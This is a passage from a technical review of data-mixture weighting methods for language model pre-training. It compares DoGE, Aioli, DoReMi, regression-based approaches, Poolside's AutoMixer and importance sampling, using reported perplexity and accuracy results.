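
DoGE beat uniform weights in one of six settings, fewer than any other method. Skill-It and Aioli, which train on each source to measure its effect on the others, did best.

### With two sources, alignment between them cancels out

Half of these settings contain only two sources, and there DoGE cannot use what the sources do for each other. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two gradients, the difference between their scores is

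$$\langle g_1,\, g_1 + g_2 \rangle - \langle g_2,\, g_1 + g_2 \rangle = \lVert g_1 \rVert^2 - \lVert g_2 \rVert^2$$

The inner product of the two sources' gradients appears in both scores, so it cancels when the scores are compared. DoGE therefore gives more weight to the source with the longer gradient, regardless of how well the two gradients align. Three of the six comparisons test gradient length, not alignment between sources.

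The cancellation happens because the alignment matrix is symmetric. The measured effects are not. For a model trained on 40% arXiv and 60% StackExchange, Chen, Hu and colleagues found:

| Fall in loss over the next 100 steps | From training on arXiv | From training on StackExchange |
|---|---|---|
| On arXiv | 0.249 | 0.058 |
| On StackExchange | 0.025 | 0.224 |
| Total | 0.274 | 0.282 |

Each source mostly helps itself, and this effect is slightly larger for arXiv. But StackExchange helps arXiv more than twice as much as arXiv helps StackExchange, which is just enough to make StackExchange the better choice overall. A symmetric matrix would make the two cross-effects equal and rank arXiv first. DoGE also ranked arXiv first, giving it an average weight of 62%, whereas a search over complete runs gave it 40%.

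In one measurement, training on C4 lowered the loss on GitHub by 0.027, while training on GitHub raised the loss on C4 by 0.010. The inner product of two gradients is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict effects with opposite signs. These effects are small and come from single runs, so chance may explain part of the asymmetry.

In discussing the measured matrices, the paper criticises DoReMi for ignoring cross-effects and Skill-It for measuring them only once, although the best source can change during training. In another run on GitHub and C4, GitHub had the larger total effect after 2,000 steps, but C4 was marginally ahead after 4,000. DoGE is designed to include cross-effects and update them at every step, but with two sources it ignores them in practice.

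### Is it enough to choose the best next round?

DoGE, Skill-It and Aioli are all greedy, since each update is meant to reduce the loss as much as possible immediately. To test whether a greedy method misses better sequences of mixtures, Chen, Hu and colleagues split 5,000 training steps into two rounds, with nine possible mixtures in each, and tried all the sequences, which took 81 runs for each pair of sources. Greedily choosing the best mixture for the first round and then the best for the second found the best sequence for two of the three pairs.

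The exception was GitHub and C4, where the greedy choice of 60% GitHub followed by 40% ended with a perplexity of 36.5. The best sequence, 30% followed by 60%, reached 34.7. That gap is several times larger than any gain over uniform weights for this pair in the earlier table, but it comes from one random seed.

Chen, Hu and colleagues conclude that greedy choice is a reasonable simplification, but their evidence supports this only for long rounds. Each round lasted 2,500 steps, so even the greedy choice accounted for effects over 2,500 steps. The experiment did not test a one-step horizon, which DoGE uses.

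### Why did DoGE do so much worse here?

On all seven SlimPajama sources, Fan and colleagues found that DoGE lowered the average perplexity, while Chen, Hu and colleagues found that DoGE raised it. Some of the possible explanations can be ruled out.

The two papers probably average perplexity differently, since the figures in *Aioli* look like arithmetic means, but this cannot explain the conflict. By the arithmetic mean, the perplexity of the 684-million-parameter models in the DoGE paper would have fallen from 24.7 to 22.8, a larger gain than Fan and colleagues reported.

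Model size does not explain DoGE's poor results either. Chen, Hu and colleagues repeated two of the settings with models of 1.4 billion parameters, twice the size of the largest in the DoGE paper. DoGE was still worse than uniform weights, by 0.55 points on arXiv and StackExchange and by 0.92 points on arXiv, StackExchange and Books.

Batch size is a better candidate explanation. Chen, Hu and colleagues trained with eight sequences per batch and, for settings with three or seven sources, reserved half of the batch for the target gradient. If their DoGE runs followed these figures, each step had four sequences for seven sources, so at least three sources contributed no text. Fan and colleagues drew text from every source at every step. In the GitHub and C4 setting, one random seed gave GitHub an average weight of 35%, close to the 30% that the search over complete runs selected. Yet the average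 result over five seeds was worse than with uniform weights, which suggests that other seeds led to quite different weights. In the DoGE paper, the weights hardly varied between seeds.

Tuning probably contributed too. Chen, Hu and colleagues tuned three settings of their own method separately for different groups of sources, but they took DoGE's settings from the original paper and code and checked that the weights moved without oscillating. DoGE was also sensitive to its settings. When they halved the length of its proxy run on all seven sources and lowered its learning rate for the weights from 0.1 to 0.03, the final perplexity rose from 27.4 to 32.3.

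The weights themselves were plausible in that they favoured web text, as in the original paper. With all seven sources, DoGE gave C4 and CommonCrawl a combined 62%, compared with 48% in the original. The largest difference was for Books, which received 16% rather than 4.5%. Small batches seem the most likely main cause of the different results, and repeating the experiment with larger batches would show whether they are. Until then, DoGE's advantage over uniform weights is best treated as fragile when the target is all the sources together.

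DoGE helped much more when the target was outside the corpus. Chen, Hu and colleagues trained on arXiv, Books and GitHub, with StackExchange as the target. Uniform weights gave a perplexity of 39.6 and DoGE gave 32.0, the best of all the methods. A search over ten complete runs reached 32.4, the regression 33.3, Skill-It 33.9 and Aioli 35.6. This is a single setting, but the DoGE paper also reported far larger gains for held-out targets.

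### Aioli: measuring effects with short trials

Aioli replaces the inner products with measurements taken during the main run. It divides training into 20 rounds, and each round begins with a series of trials:

1. For every source, define a trial mixture that leans towards it. With two sources, the trial mixtures are 62.5% and 37.5%, and the reverse.
2. Train on the trial mixtures in random order for a few steps at a time, visiting each of them several times.
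3. After each short interval, measure how much the loss on every source has changed, and average the changes for each trial mixture.
4. Solve the linear law for the effect matrix, update the weights with the multiplicative rule, and train on the new mixture for the rest of the round.

Suppose that the loss on arXiv falls by 0.10 on the mixture that leans towards arXiv and by 0.06 on the one that leans towards StackExchange. The two effects then satisfy

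$$0.625\,a + 0.375\,b = 0.10, \qquad 0.375\,a + 0.625\,b = 0.06$$

The solution is $a = 0.16$ and $b = 0$, so the whole effect on arXiv comes from arXiv itself and none from StackExchange. The measured effects include everything that the inner product leaves out, such as curvature, momentum and the optimiser's rescaling, and they can be asymmetric.

The difference between the two estimated effects is four times the difference between the two measurements, so measurement errors also grow fourfold. With two sources, each interval lasted only four training steps. On arXiv and StackExchange, the improvement ranged from 0.003 to 0.283 points, depending on how much of each round went to trials.

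Aioli beat uniform weights in all six settings, and no other method did so as consistently. The average improvement was 0.27 points, less than 1% of the average perplexity of 33.8. Aioli needs no extra training run, but evaluating the model on every source after each interval can take a lot of computation, as it did in Ge and colleagues' comparison.

The source of Aioli's gain is unclear. Chen, Hu and colleagues report the weights for only one run on all seven sources, and in that run every source averaged between 14.0% and 14.4%, almost exactly the uniform share. With only GitHub and C4, the averages were 50.5% and 49.5%. Aioli therefore cannot have gained much from finding a better overall mixture in these runs. The gain must have come from the order of the text or from the trials themselves. A uniform run interrupted by the same trials would show which, but the paper does not include one.

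A similar doubt applies to a second experiment. Other methods learnt weights on shortened runs, and full-length runs used those weights before switching to Aioli partway through. The switch lowered perplexity in 28 of 30 cases, by 1.2 points on average. But Aioli starts by moving the weights back to uniform, and that alone would repair many of the bad mixtures.

The benchmark scores do not help in choosing between methods. Across the models trained on the seven sources, lower perplexity went with lower average accuracy. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions on which accuracy ranged from 39% to 61%, accounts for nearly all of this pattern. Without BoolQ, the model with the best overall average and the model trained with uniform weights both score about 29%.

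### DoReMi: loss gaps instead of gradients

Xie, Pham and colleagues designed DoReMi to protect the sources on which a model lags furthest behind what it could achieve. It first trains a reference model with uniform weights, then trains a proxy model whose weights change at every step:

$$\alpha_j \propto \alpha_j^{\text{old}} \exp\Big(\eta\, \max\big(L_j^{\text{proxy}} - L_j^{\text{reference}},\, 0\big)\Big)$$

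The difference in the exponent is the excess loss. As in DoGE, the large model trains on the proxy's average weights.

Subtracting the reference loss solves the problem that unpredictable text causes for gradient length. If the reference model and the proxy both have a loss of 4.0 on such text, the excess loss is zero and the source gains no weight. But excess loss doesn't measure transfer, because excess loss on GitHub can raise only GitHub's weight, even if training on another source would reduce it faster.

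*Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) shows how the two signals fit together. Its aim is to make one language model's predictions resemble those of a chosen target model. Let $d$ be the list of loss gaps between the two models, one per source, and $G$ the alignment matrix. A step on a mixture $\alpha$ lowers the losses in proportion to $G\alpha$, so the ideal weights satisfy

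$$G\,\alpha \propto d$$

Suppose the gaps are 5 and 3, the squared gradient lengths are 4 and 2, and the inner product is 1. Equal weights solve the equation, because $4 + 1 = 5$ and $1 + 2 = 3$. The first source has the larger gap, but the model also learns it faster, so it needs no extra weight. A rule that exponentiates the gaps and ignores $G$ would give the first source 88% of the weight. The paper's practical method still drops $G$, because computing it takes too much time and memory for large models. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter model, this simpler rule brought the predictions closer to the target model's than the Pile's original weights did.

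DoReMi's results in the *Aioli* comparison show how a method that leaves out cross-effects can fail. DoReMi beat uniform weights in three settings but failed badly in two, where it gave GitHub 86% and 71% of the weight. It also needs two extra training runs, while DoGE needs one.

### Regression on many small runs

A developer can also skip the theory of single steps, train many models on different mixtures, and fit a formula that predicts the final loss from the weights. DML, short for data mixing laws, uses

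$$L_i(\alpha) = c_i + b_i \exp\Big(-\sum_j A_{ij}\,\alpha_j\Big)$$

Here the matrix $A$ describes effects over a complete run. Chen, Hu and colleagues found an average $R^2$ of 0.991 for this formula, and it stayed above 0.98 when they started from the later Pythia checkpoints. So the weights predict the final loss well if enough models have been trained to fit the formula.

The main obstacle is the number of runs, since DML needs at least $k+1$ of them for $k$ sources. Ten runs were enough to beat uniform weights in all three settings with two sources. With seven sources, ten is barely above the minimum of eight, and DML raised the perplexity by 1.64 points. Shortening each run from 40,000 steps to 2,000 made the result worse, and the mixture DML selected gave a perplexity of 37.7, compared with 26.4 for uniform weights. Effects measured early in training predicted the full run poorly, even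 with a formula that fits full runs almost perfectly.

RegMix uses small training runs, including 512 proxy models in the comparison with FastMix. It predicts performance with an ensemble of decision trees because a linear formula fit less well ($R^2 = 0.87$).

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes regression at production scale. Poolside develops coding models, and its AutoMixer method chose the pre-training mixture for Laguna XS.2, which has 33 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. AutoMixer works as follows:

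1. Start from a mixture designed by hand and sample about 60 variations of it, covering more than 50 groups of data.
2. Train a proxy model of about 0.5 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of each variation.
3. Test every proxy on benchmarks for coding, mathematics, science, common sense and general knowledge, and fit a separate nonlinear formula for each of these abilities.
4. Find the weights with the best predicted combination of abilities, with a penalty for moving far from the original mixture.

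The proxies read 3.6 trillion tokens in total. Laguna XS.2 trained on more than 30 trillion tokens and uses at least six times as many parameters per token, so one round of proxies took at most about 2% of the main run's computation. DoGE's single proxy would take far less, but even 60 proxies are practical at this scale.

Poolside tested the resulting mixture on a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Compared with the hand-designed mixture, it raised scores by 43% on HumanEval+ (short programs) and 41% on GSM8K (school mathematics). On tests that AutoMixer had not used, scores rose by 25% for MATH and 39% for LiveCodeBench. These tests also cover mathematics and code, so they do not measure whether the mixture helps with unrelated skills. Scores on four common-sense and science tests fell by 0.9% to 6.8%. All of these percentages are relative changes. Poolside did not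 compare AutoMixer with uniform weights or with a gradient-based method.

AutoMixer predicts benchmark scores directly, whereas the gradient inner product used in DoGE predicts a change in loss. Better gradient estimates would not give DoGE this advantage.

### Gradient alignment against text similarity

For a target outside the corpus, the natural alternative to DoGE is importance sampling, which groups the corpus by text similarity and matches the target's distribution over the groups. Grangier and colleagues compared the two methods on six targets other than MMLU, with the same model size and amount of training. Fan, the first author of the DoGE paper, also worked on this comparison, so a careless implementation of DoGE is unlikely to explain the results. The first three rows give perplexity and the last three give accuracy.

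| Target | No weighting | DoGE, 64 clusters | Text classifier | Importance sampling, 262,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed (medical papers) | 8.96 | 7.44 | 6.88 | 6.88 |
| StackExchange | 15.45 | 11.50 | 11.45 | 10.50 |
| Wikipedia | 11.86 | 11.44 | 10.29 | 10.22 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 58.4% | 66.2% | 68.2% | 71.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder questions) | 27.4% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 38.6% |
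| RewardBench (mathematics and code) | 62.1% | 67.4% | 69.4% | 70.0% |

DoGE improved on unweighted training for every target, which is good evidence that gradient alignment finds useful data. But it came last among the three weighting methods every time, even behind a simple classifier that kept the 2.5% of the corpus most similar to the target.

As on MMLU, most of importance sampling's lead came from using finer clusters. With 64 clusters, the same number as DoGE, it had a perplexity of 7.28 on PubMed, against 7.44 for DoGE. Its accuracy was 65.2% on ARC-Easy and 33.0% on ARC-Challenge, against 66.2% and 33.3% for DoGE. These accuracy gaps are well within sampling error, since the tests have about 1,200 and 600 questions. The two methods also favoured many of the same clusters, though with different weights.

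When both methods used the same clusters, gradients had no clear advantage over text similarity and took more computation. Both methods required embedding the whole corpus to form the clusters, which took 5,400 GPU-hours. After that, importance sampling only has to count the target examples in each cluster, while DoGE has to train a proxy model for every new target, here one with 110 million parameters for 100,000 steps.

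The ranking of the methods depends on how much target text is available for fine-tuning. With 14 million tokens of PubMed, perplexity after fine-tuning was 5.11 for importance sampling, 5.41 for DoGE and 6.34 without weighting. With 7.5 billion tokens, all three were between 4.44 and 4.47. On StackExchange, DoGE had slightly lower perplexity than importance sampling once there were 1.2 billion tokens for fine-tuning (5.30 against 5.38).

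### Measured transfer between targets

Grangier and colleagues also tested each specialised model on the other models' targets. Their table directly measures transfer at equal compute, because every model trained on the same number of tokens and was compared with one trained on unweighted text.

| Model weighted for | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unweighted) | 58.4% | 27.5% | 30.1% | 62.2% |
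| ARC | 71.3% | 38.6% | 28.9% | 60.9% |
| MMLU | 63.4% | 28.7% | 33.4% | 65.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.4% | 23.4% | 26.4% | 70.1% |

Transfer between MMLU and ARC depended strongly on direction. Weighting the corpus for MMLU raised accuracy on ARC-Easy by 5 points, while weighting it for ARC lowered accuracy on MMLU by 1.2 points. MMLU covers many school and university subjects, including science, so text chosen for it should help with ARC's science questions, but text chosen for ARC leaves out much of what MMLU tests.

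This asymmetry is consistent with gradient alignment, unlike the asymmetry between single sources. Each specialised mixture replaces ordinary web text, so its benefit for another target is, to first order, the inner product of that target's gradient with the difference between the specialised and ordinary mixtures' gradients. This quantity can change when the two targets swap roles.

Transfer also changed with the size of the model and the length of training, which increased together:

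| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 350M parameters, 40B tokens | 1.3B parameters, 120B tokens | 6.7B parameters, 350B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| On MMLU, when weighted for ARC | +0.4 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| On ARC-Easy, when weighted for MMLU | +6.1 | +5.0 | +0.1 |

The gain of 0.4 points is within sampling error, but the trend in both rows is evidence against relying on proxy models. A developer who measured transfer on the smallest model would have expected MMLU text to help greatly with ARC-Easy, but it made no difference on the largest model. This problem affects any measurement on a small model, whether it uses gradients, short trials or complete runs.

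### What developers report using

Simple rules remain common in practice. In their survey, Chen, Miao and colleagues describe proportional sampling as a common default in large-scale training, and list the rules behind several multilingual models. These models use temperature-based sampling, which raises each source's share of the corpus $p_i$ to a power and rescales the results:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

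A temperature $T$ of 1 gives proportional sampling, and a very high temperature gives nearly uniform weights. XLM-R and mT5 were trained with a temperature of 3.33. If one language makes up 90% of a corpus and another 10%, this temperature changes their weights to 66% and 34%. For mmBERT, the temperature was raised from 1.43 to 3.33 in stages, which changed the mixture during training without using any measurements of the model.

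Poolside hand-designed the data mixture for Laguna M.1, a model with 226 billion parameters, and later found that the mixture repeated small high-quality datasets too often and divided the training budget poorly. For Laguna XS.2, it introduced AutoMixer, which learnt the weights and increased the shares of web text, mathematics and synthetic text about code. Raw code still received the largest share, 30.6%, followed by synthetic text and code at 25.4% and web pages at 25.2%. Poolside also changed its web filtering and generated much more synthetic text for Laguna XS.2, so comparing the two models cannot isolate the effect of the learnt mixture.

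Gradient-based weighting has had some industrial use as well, in the trials of FastMix by Tan and colleagues.
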